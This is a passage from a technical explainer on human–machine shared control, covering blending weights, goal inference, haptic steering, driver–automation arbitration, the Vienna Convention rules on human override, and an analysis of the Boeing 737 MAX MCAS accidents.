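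P(first door) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The agent therefore plans for the first door and commands 30 degrees left.

The designer still has to turn 0.75 into a weight. With two doors, a probability of 0.5 means that the agent has no idea which is the goal, yet using the probability directly as the weight would give it half the control. Rescaling the probability as 2p − 1 reduces the weight to 0 in this case. A weight based on entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, does the same. Normalised entropy is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain, so α can be 1 minus the normalised entropy.

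| Rule for α | First door at 0.75 | First door at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The probability itself | α = 0.75, robot turns 25° | α = 0.90, robot turns 28° |
| 2p − 1 | α = 0.50, robot turns 20° | α = 0.80, robot turns 26° |
| 1 − normalised entropy | α = 0.19, robot turns 14° | α = 0.53, robot turns 21° |

All three are "confidence-based", but given the same belief, they turn the robot by different amounts, from 14 to 25 degrees. A specification should therefore give the formula.

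The probability can also rise much too fast. If the operator holds the joystick still and the program treats each reading as new evidence, the first door's probability reaches 0.9 after the second reading and 0.996 after the fifth. At 20 readings a second, five readings take a quarter of a second, and in that time she has told the robot almost nothing new. The program has to slow the update, for instance by mixing in some of the previous belief each time.

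### Inferring the goal from the path so far

A single joystick reading is weak evidence, and the route a person has already taken often says more. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, compared two ways of guessing which object somebody wants a robot arm to grasp. The "amnesic" method picks whichever object is nearest now. The memory-based method asks how much of a detour the path so far would be for each object, on the assumption that people take roughly efficient routes. In its simplest form,

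P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × e^−(cost of path so far + cheapest cost from here − cheapest cost from the start)

In this example, cost is distance in metres. Door A is 5 metres from the robot's starting point and door B is 4. After driving 3 metres, the robot is 2.2 metres from A and 2 metres from B. The amnesic method picks B because it is closer. But the full route to A would be 5.2 metres, a detour of 0.2, while the full route to B would be 5 metres, a detour of 1. With equal priors, these detours give A a probability of about 0.69.

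In Dragan and Srinivasa's data, the memory-based method identified the right object for significantly more of each movement. The person's target was always the farther object, which puts the amnesic method at a disadvantage, but they estimate that the memory-based method would have done better even without this. The memory-based method has a weakness when two goals lie in a line. A person heading for the nearer goal is also on the perfect route to the farther one, so a slight wobble shifts the prediction towards the farther one. People also don't always take short routes, and some participants moved the arm one joint at a time.

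### Choosing the weight

A fixed weight is the easiest blending scheme to explain and test. SAPS compared it with two alternatives and with people steering alone. In all three blending schemes, the model had full control whenever the person let go of the controls.

| While the person is steering | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the model | 44.0% | 34.5% |
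| Fixed weight, α = 0.5 | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Weight depends on agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Person takes over, α = 0 | 65.5% | 77.4% |

The fixed weight did not improve success in simulation, probably because one of the two tasks required people to push steadily against the model's movement. At equal weights, opposite commands of the same size cancel out.

The agreement rule sets the model's share of control to α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the model's command and the person's. α is about 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 0.002 when they are opposed. The model therefore leads only when the two commands are similar, and yields to the person when they conflict. This suits a model that usually fails alone, as this one did. The ranking of the two best rules reversed between simulation and the real arm, so the study gives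 little reason to prefer either.

A weight α based on confidence can be timid or aggressive. Dragan and Srinivasa measured confidence as 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. In the timid mode, α rose with confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took full control as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Eight people used both modes on easy and hard grasps, with the prediction deliberately wrong half the time. Tasks averaged about 28 seconds. A wrong prediction added about 30 seconds, and the aggressive mode added about 19. But when the task was hard and the prediction was right, the aggressive mode was faster for every user. They calculate that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16 percent of cases. With eight participants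 that figure is rough, but a designer can measure how often the predictor is wrong and choose the mode accordingly.

The measure of confidence may be wrong. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) tested blending with monkeys that steered a robot through an implanted brain interface while an obstacle appeared partway through the movement. Success rose from 57.1 percent under direct control to 79.4 percent with blending. In one of the failures, the monkey tried to correct the course late, but the program had assigned high confidence to the wrong target and overrode the correction.

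Designers can cap α as a precaution, but the cap has to be lower than many would expect. Suppose the agent is sure of the first door and steers 30 degrees left, while the operator steers 30 degrees right. If α reaches a cap of 0.8, the robot still turns 18 degrees left. The robot turns right only if α is below 0.5.

Safety-based weights depend on a measure of danger, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A robot might keep α at 0 beyond 2 metres and raise it steadily to 1 at half a metre. Because α multiplies the agent's command, raising it helps only if that command leads away from the obstacle. An agent that is steering towards the wrong door, past a wall it has not detected, becomes more dangerous as its weight rises. Hagenow and colleagues describe a scheme that does the opposite, returning authority to the human as the robot's camera measurements get worse.

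Being close to the goal can justify giving the agent more control or less. In Dragan and Srinivasa's method, the agent's confidence grows as it nears the goal, because it becomes clearer which object the person wants. In *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015), a robot put a peg into a hole, and α fell towards 0 near the end, giving the person more control. The robot knew which hole to use, but its estimate of the hole's position could be slightly off, and a small error matters most at the rim. A designer should ask whether the agent is unsure what the person wants or where things are, since these call for different levels of agent control at the same distance from the goal.

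A single formula becomes hard to tune when it has to cover several such considerations. *A Shared Autonomy Architecture* (Sang, Norris et al., 2026) divides a vehicle's arbiter into two tiers. The upper tier selects a policy with fuzzy logic, which lets a condition such as "poor visibility" be partly true, so that a noisy sensor doesn't flip the decision. The lower tier tunes the numerical weights. A separate module adjusts the operator's input for her skill and habits before it reaches the arbiter. One of the paper's two case studies is a concept design for vehicles in varied surroundings. The other uses the arbiter as a test bed, where an established driving program shares authority with a new one under assessment. This seems a sensible use of blending, because the tester can give the new program more authority as it proves reliable.

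### When the average of two safe commands is unsafe

Suppose a post stands directly in front of the robot. The operator steers 20 degrees left and the agent steers 20 degrees right. Either command alone would be safe, but with α at 0.5 they average to zero, and the robot drives into the post.

Adjusting the weight helps little. If the robot needs 15 degrees to clear the post, every α between 0.125 and 0.875 causes a collision. The other weights give one party nearly all the control, so the scheme in effect goes back to trading control. Raising α gradually as confidence grows is no better, because the robot's heading then sweeps across the post.

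The agreement rule from SAPS would avoid the collision, but for a poor reason. Both commands point mostly forwards and are only 40 degrees apart, so the rule treats them as agreeing and sets α to 0.99. The robot passes on the right, and the operator's choice has almost no effect, even though it was a good one.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* addresses a related case where the operator commands "up", the agent commands "right", and no single command lies between them. It blends the probabilities of the two commands instead of the commands themselves. At equal weights, the robot would follow the operator half the time and the agent the other half. To get around the post, the robot would have to keep to its choice until it had passed. If it chose again 20 times a second, the choices would average out and it would drive roughly straight ahead.

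### Choosing a side

Dragan and Srinivasa's policy blending removes some of these conflicts before the commands are averaged. The agent's command is supposed to predict what the person is trying to do, so if she is passing the post on the left, the agent should plan to pass on the left too, and any weight is then safe. This requires the agent to predict the side as well as the goal, because an agent that infers only "the door beyond the post" can be right about the goal and still plan to pass on the right. In a longer version of the work, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

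In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) have the agent plan while it is still unsure of the person's goal. They treat the goal as a hidden part of the situation and the person's inputs as evidence about it, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning one in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. Solving one exactly takes too much computation, so they approximate the solution. They score each action for each possible goal, as if the agent were about to learn the true goal, and average the scores, weighted by each goal's probability.

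Suppose that turning towards the first door leads to a 10-second trip if the operator wants that door and a 16-second trip if she wants the other, while going straight on for now leads to an 11-second trip either way. If the probability that she wants the first door is 0.75, turning takes 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 16 = 11.5 seconds on average, so the agent helps by going straight on. It turns only when the probability exceeds five sixths. A scheme that predicts one goal and then blends would already be steering towards the first door at 0.75.

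This method averages costs and picks one action. If a collision has a high cost, driving at the post is never the best action once the robot is near it. In a user study, people finished faster and with less input than under a standard method that predicts and then blends, but their ratings were mixed because some minded the loss of control. The method assumes that the agent knows the possible goals, how people steer towards each one, and how the robot moves. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) relaxes those assumptions by having the agent learn from trial and error.

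Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, explains what goes wrong with the average. He starts from a joint probability for the paths of the operator, the robot and the people around them, and defines the best command as the most probable combination. If the operator's input is taken literally and the agent's preferred path has a single bell curve around it, the answer is exactly the weighted average, with

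α = γ / (γ + σ)

σ is the variance of the agent's bell curve, and γ sets how far the robot may stray from the operator's wishes. A more certain agent has a smaller σ and so a larger weight. Blending is therefore a sound method when there is one good route. A post creates two good routes, one on each side. Trautman proves that when the operator's or the agent's distribution has several peaks, the average is generally not the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator.

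His remedy is to keep every safe route as a candidate and score each by how good it is and how close it is to what the operator seems to want. Suppose the agent rates the right-hand route 0.6 and the left-hand one 0.4, and the operator is steering left. The right-hand route is 40 degrees from her command, so with a tolerance of 20 degrees its rating is multiplied by e^−2, or 0.14, which gives a score of 0.08. The left-hand route matches her command, so its rating is multiplied by 1 and its score is 0.4. The robot goes left, although the agent alone would have gone right.

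Trautman also objects that many blending schemes, including the one in the two-door example, use the operator's input twice, first to infer her goal and then again in the average. The objection is statistically correct, but the second use lets her nudge the robot directly when the inference is wrong, and a designer might keep it for that reason. Trautman ran no experiments, and in his proof he measures blending against his own definition of the best command. But the collision with the post doesn't depend on that definition, and designers of any scheme that averages directions have to deal with it.

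A simpler solution is to use optimisation to find the safe command closest to the operator's. If she steers 20 degrees left, the program leaves her command unchanged, but if she steers 5 degrees left, it increases the angle to 15, where the robot just clears the post. Steering one degree left or one degree right would then produce turns in opposite directions, so a shaky hand could make the robot swerve from side to side. Hysteresis, as in LazyDAgger's two thresholds, would prevent this.

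Game theory treats the human and the agent as players, each with its own objective. Farhadi and colleagues list several experiments of this kind, including some in which a person and an industrial arm carry or guide an object together and their roles shift with the force between them. A game doesn't by itself solve the problem of the post. Suppose the robot's heading is the sum of the two players' efforts, and each player minimizes the square of its effort plus the square of the difference between the robot's heading and the one it prefers. In equilibrium the operator pushes 20 degrees left, the agent pushes 20 degrees right, and the robot drives straight into the post. The objectives must also penalize collisions. There may then be two equilibria, one on each side of the post, and the system still needs a way to choose between them.

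### Predictive control that uses gaze

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method built at Amazon for picking items out of a container with a remote arm. The method combines goal inference, a confidence-based weight and optimisation. Model predictive control means planning a few steps ahead, carrying out the beginning of the plan and then planning again.

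The program watches where the operator steers and where she looks. It discards rapid eye movements, since people take in little during them, and keeps only gazes that stay nearly still for at least a tenth of a second. From both signals it updates a probability for each of six items, and from those it computes the normalised entropy H. It then looks ten steps ahead for the path with the lowest total of

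H × (distance from the operator's commanded position)² + (1 − H) × Σ P(item) × (distance from that item)²

subject to speed limits and a minimum distance from obstacles. (The full version adds a term for the gripper's orientation, which the experiment left out.)

Twenty people used this method and two others to pick three items in a set order. The "distance-weighted" method pulls the arm towards every item according to how near it is. The "proximity" method leaves the person in full control until the arm is close to a target specified beforehand, and then finishes the approach.

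| | Gaze and entropy | Proximity | Distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control", out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The gains in speed are large and statistically significant, but their cause is less clear. The new method helps from the start of the movement, while the proximity method starts helping later, and only the new method uses gaze. Genua and colleagues have yet to test it without gaze, so the entropy weight may explain only part of the gains. Participants' answers about control, predictability and workload did not differ significantly between the two methods. The agent's average share of control was 0.68 with the new method and 0.23 with the proximity method, so at least in this task people gave up much of the control without feeling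 that they had.

With the experiment's settings, and ignoring the limits on speed and obstacles, the optimisation still produces an average: H times the operator's position plus (1 − H) times the probability-weighted average of the items' positions. This is the blending formula with α = 1 − H. Suppose the program has ruled out four of the six items and finds the other two equally likely. The normalised entropy H is then 0.39, so the agent has 61 percent of the weight and pulls the arm towards the empty space between the two items. This may do no harm while the arm is far away, but close to the items it would be safer to set α from the gap in probability between the two likeliest items.

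### Haptic shared control

An operator with an ordinary joystick can't feel how much of her command reaches the robot. In the aggressive mode, some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed the robot's motion without realising they were no longer in control. Losey, McDonald and colleagues, in *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control*, count feedback to the human as an essential part of shared control, alongside intent detection and arbitration. Haptic shared control provides this feedback through the operator's hands, because the human and the agent both apply force to the same steering device.

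A car's steering wheel can do the averaging mechanically. Imagine that the driver and the automation each hold the wheel with a spring, the driver's pulling towards 10 degrees left and the automation's towards straight ahead. If the springs are equally stiff, the wheel settles at 5 degrees left. In general,

α = automation's stiffness / (automation's stiffness + driver's stiffness)

If the driver tightens her grip until her spring is three times as stiff, α falls to 0.25 and the wheel moves to 7.5 degrees. She changes the arbitration weight without pressing a button, and she can feel the automation pulling against her. In *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) held the automation's stiffness constant on a test bench, and the steering angle did follow the average of the driver's and the automation's target angles.

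The car can still hit the post with such a wheel, because it goes straight on if the driver and the agent pull equally hard in opposite directions. But the driver feels the resistance at once and can push harder or give way, whereas someone with a plain joystick sees only that the vehicle isn't turning.

Most partially automated cars add the driver's steering torque directly to the controller's, which Nakade and colleagues say causes problems. The controller treats the driver's input as a disturbance to resist, like a gust of wind. Engineers therefore make the controller weak enough for a person to overcome, but it then follows bends poorly. The assistance switches off when the driver's torque exceeds a set level and returns when she relaxes, so the sharing stops just when she disagrees most. Lane-keeping systems that apply a brief corrective torque can, at worst, bounce the car from one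 lane marking to the other.

The proposed alternative is admittance control, which turns the driver's force into a change in the target steering angle. Suppose the automation's target is 5 degrees left for a bend, and the driver pushes right. A simulated steering system converts her push into 2 degrees, so the controller holds the wheel at 3 degrees left. The controller can be as strong as the designers choose, because it no longer has to be weak for the driver to have an effect. The designers can set separately how much resistance she feels, and can vary it with how firmly she appears to be steering. Estimating that firmness from the sensors in ordinary cars is difficult. On the test bench, the estimation program tended to underestimate the angle the driver wanted and overestimate how stiffly she held the wheel.

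The system also adopts the driver's path as its new plan if her deviation is large enough and lasts. Otherwise, a car that she had steered into the next lane would drift back when she relaxed her hands. The delivery robot's operator has the same problem when she steers left round the van and lets go. Nakade and colleagues tested this method in a driving simulator and in a real car that changed lanes twice at 60 kilometres an hour. The method treats a steering movement as a tactical decision once it has lasted long enough, but the designer still has to choose how long. Researchers also disagree about whether sharing control in this way serves drivers better than transferring it completely between driver and automation.

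### Generative models

Generative models learn from examples to produce new things of the same kind, such as text, images or robot movements. Only ten of the 195 papers in the survey by Hagenow and colleagues used generative modelling, and three, all from 2024, used large language models. Researchers have since used generative models at almost every step of the blending loop.

The earliest use was to simplify the input. A person may have only a two-way joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. A model trained on recorded movements can learn which joint movements belong together, so that pushing the stick in one direction makes the arm reach and tilt near a cup but move differently near a drawer. Some systems use a language model to switch between these movements, so the person doesn't have to change modes by hand.

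Diffusion models can replace the weighted average. In training, a program adds random noise to recorded actions, and the model learns to remove it. In use, the program adds some noise to the person's command, and the model turns the result into a plausible action. Adding more noise moves the action away from the person's command and toward what is typical in the training examples, so the amount of noise sets the balance, as α does in the weighted average. If the training examples pass a post on the left or the right but never hit it, the resulting action should also pass on one side. This depends on the examples, and the model may not steer around a post in an unfamiliar place.

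A person can also influence how a finished model generates movements. Hagenow and colleagues describe Inference-Time Policy Steering, in which a person draws a sketch, marks a point or gives the arm a small push, and the program favours possible movements from the model that fit this input. *Assistron* (2026) identifies the phases of a task in which a ready-made robot model needs help and feeds the person's commands into the process that generates its movements. SAPS blends the person's commands only with the model's final output. This is cruder, but it works with any model that outputs movements, including one whose internals the designer can't access.

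Goal inference may be changing the most. Earlier methods need a list of goals, but *I See What You Want* (November 2026) trains a model to watch the camera images while a person steers and to describe in words both the current action and the overall task. When the person hands over control, that description becomes the instruction for a second model, which continues the task. Nobody has to list the doors or items in advance, or type anything. However, the description has no α, so if it says "put the cup in the sink" and the person wanted it on the shelf, the robot will take it to the sink with full authority. Showing the person the description before the robot acts on it would take a second or two and would let them catch this error.

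## Settling disagreements and overrides

If a person wants the cup on the shelf but sees the arm carrying it to the sink, they will grab the controls. A rule then has to settle whose command the arm follows, and the right rule depends on why the person and the agent disagree.

| Cause | For the delivery robot | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different goals | The operator wants to clear the pavement for an ambulance crew; the agent is trying to deliver on time | A rule about which goal comes first |
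| Different information | The operator sees an open doorway on her video; the robot's sensors detect a glass door | Passing on what each has detected |
| Different plans for the same goal | One is heading for the customer's door by the ramp, the other round the back | Picking either plan and keeping to it |
| A false belief about who is in control | The operator thinks she is steering, but the agent has taken over | Showing her who is in control |

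Giving the operator a stronger override helps with only some disagreements. If she wrongly believes that a glass door is open, she will use the override to drive the robot into the glass.

### When both sides can take control

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse such conflicts for the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. They define a conflict as a situation where one party's goal prevents the other from achieving a goal of its own. They also grade each party's authority over a resource, such as a robot's steering. A party with "access" can use the steering but has to wait until the other releases it. A party with "pre-emptability" can take the steering from the other at any time, and one with a "control guarantee" can't lose it to the other. A party's grade depends on who the other party is, so an operator may be able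 to take the steering from the agent but not from the bumper switch.

If both parties have only access, neither can interrupt the other. If both can pre-empt, they can take the steering from each other indefinitely. A designer can avoid this by giving one of them a higher grade, but a safety function added later may bring the problem back.

This happened in an experiment that Tessier and Dehais describe. A ground robot searched for targets, and a remote operator took over to identify each one. While the operator was steering, the experimenters triggered a battery failure, which made the robot return to base by itself. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode display blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Back to base" appeared. Nine of the 13 operators didn't take in any of this. Eye tracking showed that they had kept looking at the video,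 and they went on trying to identify the target while the robot tried to return to base.

In a second experiment, with 11 people, a message replaced the video for four seconds, stating that the battery had failed and the robot was returning. Nine people gave up control immediately. The other two said they had understood, but thought they had enough time before the battery ran out. They now knew who was in control. The remaining disagreement was about how long the battery would last, and a display of the minutes remaining might have settled it.

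The groups were small and the second experiment had no comparison group, but the improvement was large. It probably came from where the message appeared, since the first group's screen had also shown the same information. But blanking the video can be dangerous, because a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers six metres in four seconds. The screen should go blank only when the robot has stopped or can safely drive itself.

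### Settling the manoeuvre before the steering

The robot in that experiment announced a decision it had already made. Kelsch (2012), in *Arbitration between Driver and Automation*, a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, recommends negotiating before the decision is made. He defines arbitration between human and machine as a negotiation that has to end, within the time available, in a shared intention and a suitable action. He treats an override as a very simple special case, and warns that a plain switch between two intentions can chatter, or flip rapidly back and forth, as a single confidence threshold does. In the first phase of arbitration, "moderation", each side tries to influence the other, and a decision follows. Moderation works better if the automation has more than one acceptable option, such as following the vehicle in front or changing lanes, because it can then make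 a concession.

If the danger grows, the automation can escalate from informing the driver to warning her, supporting her steering and finally intervening. A driver can also negotiate through the controls. Using the indicator to switch off a lane-departure warning is simple but lets her express very little. She can express much more through steering force, but measurements of it are noisy on a real road, so the software has to filter them before treating a push on the wheel as an objection.

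In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues built a layered arbiter of this kind for H-Mode, the scheme modelled on a rider and a horse. Its three units each settle a different question, and a "coupling valve" forms the final command.

| Part of the arbiter | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Mode unit | How much control the driver and the automation each have |
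| Manoeuvre unit | Whether to follow, turn or change lanes |
| Trajectory unit | The exact path, the speed and the distance to other vehicles |
| Coupling valve | The single command for steering and acceleration |

Suppose a car in loose rein, with the automation doing most of the steering, comes up behind a lorry. The automation favours staying behind it, but the driver wants to overtake.

The mode unit checks how control is divided between the driver and the automation. The driver can change the mode by pressing a button or by tightening or loosening her grip on the control stick. Separate grip thresholds prevent small changes from having an effect. The automation can start a change only to reduce its own share of control, when it can no longer handle the situation. The unit also will not hand control to a driver whose hands are off the stick. In this case she is holding it loosely, so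 the car stays in loose rein.

The manoeuvre unit scores every currently possible manoeuvre by its advantages and disadvantages. If following the lorry scores 7 and overtaking scores 5, the unit would follow the lorry in secured rein, where the driver is temporarily out of the loop. In loose rein the driver chooses, so when she pushes the stick to the left, the unit selects "change to left lane" despite its lower score.

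The trajectory unit then projects the new path onto the driver's view of the road. She may have steered left only to move over slightly within her lane and see past the lorry. If the automation has misread her, she can see the mistake in the projected path and correct it.

By the time the coupling valve combines the commands, both sides are steering along the same path, so averaging the commands is harmless. Blending them while one side was still steering to overtake could have sent the car between the lanes, much like the robot that hit the post.

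The driver's choice has limits. If she heads for an obstacle at high speed in tight rein, the stick gives a double tick, then vibrates and pushes back harder. If she still does nothing to improve the situation, the automation disconnects her from the steering and either brakes or swerves by itself. She regains control as the car returns to a safe path. Baltzer and colleagues describe this for when there is an obstacle ahead and when the car is leaving the road. A driver who steers towards a car she hasn't seen in the next lane would presumably need the same intervention.

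Twenty people aged 19 to 34 tried the prototype in a driving simulator and rated it on seven-point scales.

| Question | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Did they understand the changes of mode? | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| Did they know which mode they were in? | 5.35 | 1.93 |
| Was the division of control in loose rein comfortable? | 6.1 | 0.85 |
| How good was the steering during lane changes? | 5.63 | 0.76 |

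Participants felt most comfortable in loose rein, which surprised the researchers. They said it felt safer than tight rein and more enjoyable than secured rein, where they had little to do.

The study gives little evidence about disagreements. Baltzer and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler arbiter and no test of conflicts between driver and automation, and they say the scheme for disconnecting the driver still needs experiments. Ratings of how well people knew the mode varied widely, and they are a weak measure of mode confusion because people who are wrong about the mode don't know it. The nine operators who missed the robot's change of mode might well have rated their own awareness highly.

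### Who should have the last word

If negotiation fails or time runs out, one side has to prevail. There are good reasons for it to be the human, who may notice that the situation is one the software's designers didn't foresee, and who is usually accountable for the outcome. Tessier and Dehais want operators to be able to take over, but they also criticise designers for treating the operator as an infallible last resort.

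The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic favored human control. Kelsch quotes its rule that "Every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". An amendment in force since March 2016 relaxed the treaty. It accepts systems that influence how a vehicle drives if they meet international vehicle regulations, and accepts other such systems if the driver can override them or switch them off. A system that meets the regulations therefore satisfies the Convention even if the driver can't override it.

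A later amendment, Article 34 bis, allows an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver, provided the system complies with the applicable technical rules and national law. It entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. UNECE's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* (2020) defines such a system as one that carries out all the operational and tactical functions of driving "on a sustained basis". An emergency brake that acts for a second doesn't qualify, so it still depends on the older rules. The next amendments, in the United Nations' *Acceptance of Amendments to Articles 25 bis and 32* (2024), concerned other articles and two annexes.

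Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, has long argued that a machine should sometimes act without consent because the person can't respond in time. One of his examples is an engine failure during take-off, when the crew has very little time to choose between stopping on the runway and continuing. He and his colleagues proposed an extra level between levels 6 and 7 of the ten-level scale of automation, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and does it at once, leaving no time for a veto.

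### Testing both positions on braking and swerving

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary lorry needs 25 metres to stop with firm braking of 8 metres per second squared. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers another 30 metres first. If she hasn't begun to react when the lorry is 55 metres away, she can no longer stop in time, but the machine can still do so until the distance falls to 25 metres. The car covers those 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, during which only the machine can prevent a collision by braking. Waiting for the driver's consent would use up all of that time.

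This supports Inagaki, provided the lorry is really there. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, r the probability that the driver will deal with it in time, C the harm from a collision and F the harm from an unnecessary intervention. If an intervention reliably prevents the collision, the machine should act without consent when

p × (1 − r) × C > (1 − p) × F

Set the harm from a collision at 100. Unnecessary braking might do 5 units of harm, mostly by surprising the driver behind, while an unnecessary swerve might do 60, because it could take the car into oncoming traffic. The machine should then be at least this sure that the danger is real:

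| Action | Driver responds in time in 20% of cases | Driver responds in time in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 6% | 50% |
| Swerve | 43% | 92% |

Machine-initiated braking is therefore easy to justify when the driver is late to react, while swerving needs far better evidence. Letting the driver override the machine would reduce the harm from false alarms, so both actions would need less evidence. An override also makes the two positions easier to reconcile in practice, because Inagaki's argument concerns who may start an action, while the case for human authority depends mostly on the human being able to end it. In many cars, the brakes already come on without permission, and the driver can cancel them by pressing the accelerator hard.

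Emergency steering is harder to reconcile with an override. Kelsch reports simulator experiments in which the car turned the steering wheel itself with a torque of 4.5 to 9.9 newton metres. A weak torque lets the driver override a mistaken swerve, but also lets her spoil a correct one by holding on to the wheel. The experiments did not produce a satisfactory balance, and drivers' own reactions interfered with the evasive manoeuvre. Kelsch's group planned to use both correct and false alarms to test steering that temporarily disconnects the driver but still recognises an attempt to override. False alarms are essential in such a test because drivers most need an override when the machine is wrong.

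Airline pilots make the final decision about how to avoid a mid-air collision. Their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots carry out the manoeuvre. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed an air traffic controller's order to descend although TCAS was instructing it to climb. The other crew was also descending, as TCAS instructed, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. The first crew needed a clear rule about which instruction took priority, and the international rules on this were inconsistent. A stronger override would not have helped, because the crew could already have complied with TCAS.

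### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, by contrast, software could act repeatedly without the pilots' consent. Two of these aircraft crashed shortly after take-off: Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) reviewed the design before letting the aircraft fly again.

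The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. Near a stall, and in some tight turns, this made the control column lighter to pull than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted.

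MCAS measured that angle, the angle of attack, with a single sensor. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had wrongly calibrated a replacement sensor. On the Ethiopian aircraft, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, the sensor's vane broke off, most likely because it hit a bird. The NTSB objected that the Ethiopian final report left out the board's evidence for this. In both cases MCAS received a high reading during a normal climb and responded as it would near a stall.

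Each command moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. The pilots could oppose it in three ways, each with a weakness.

- **Pulling the column back.** This moves the elevator, the hinged surface behind the stabiliser. On the 737, pulling back normally also stops automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS bypassed that switch, because its purpose was to act while a pilot was pulling.
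- **Using the electric trim switches on the control wheel.** These overrode MCAS and moved the stabiliser back. But when the pilot released the switch, the software reset itself, and if the false reading continued, it issued a new command five seconds later.
- **Setting two cutout switches on the central stand.** This disabled MCAS for good, but the crew had to recognise the problem first and then move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which takes more effort at high speed.

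The reset was the most damaging feature. Suppose each command moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back by 2 before letting go. Each round leaves it half a degree further nose-down, so after five rounds the error equals a whole command. MCAS added a fixed amount each time regardless of the stabiliser's position, much as Friday did with its repeated postponements. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* reports 24 rounds on the Lion Air flight. Eventually the stabiliser was so far out of position that the elevator could not compensate.

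The cutout switches worked for the crew that flew the same Lion Air aircraft immediately before the accident, who used them and reached their destination. The FAA took this as evidence that an average crew could handle the failure without knowing about MCAS beforehand. But that crew didn't fully record what had happened, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew. The Indonesian investigators, whose conclusions the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, also cited the many alerts, repeated activations and distracting radio calls that the pilots faced, and criticised the pilots' handling and communication. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed should have been standard on every MAX, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

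After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. The second crash came four months later. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four false MCAS activations while the engines stayed at take-off thrust, until the pilots could no longer counter the nose-down movement with either the column or the electric trim.

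The investigators disagree about how to divide the blame. The Ethiopian report gives repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB, quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, argues that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Both can be true, but the important fact for a designer is that only one of the three crews who faced this failure recovered, and the third crashed even though the procedure had been revised. The FAA requires that, after any foreseeable failure of the new design's stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. This requirement applies whether or not the pilots were at fault.

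| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | One sensor | Two; if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight |
| Repetition | A new command five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | One command each time the angle becomes high; no reset until it has fallen again |
| Total effect | No limit across repeated commands | A limit that leaves the pilots enough elevator to control the aircraft |
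| Pilot's electric trim | Overrode MCAS, then reset it | Pauses MCAS, which can then use only what remains of the one command |

Boeing also made the sensor warning standard and added a monitor that compares the two flight computers' stabiliser commands and shuts off a faulty one. Leeham News argues that correcting the reset alone would have made a false activation harmless. That is plausible for these two accidents, but the other changes protect against different faults, including a very rare flight-computer failure that Boeing and the FAA found during their review.

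### Rules for a machine that can override people

Suppose the delivery robot has a kerb guard, software that steers it away from the edge of the pavement and can overrule the operator.

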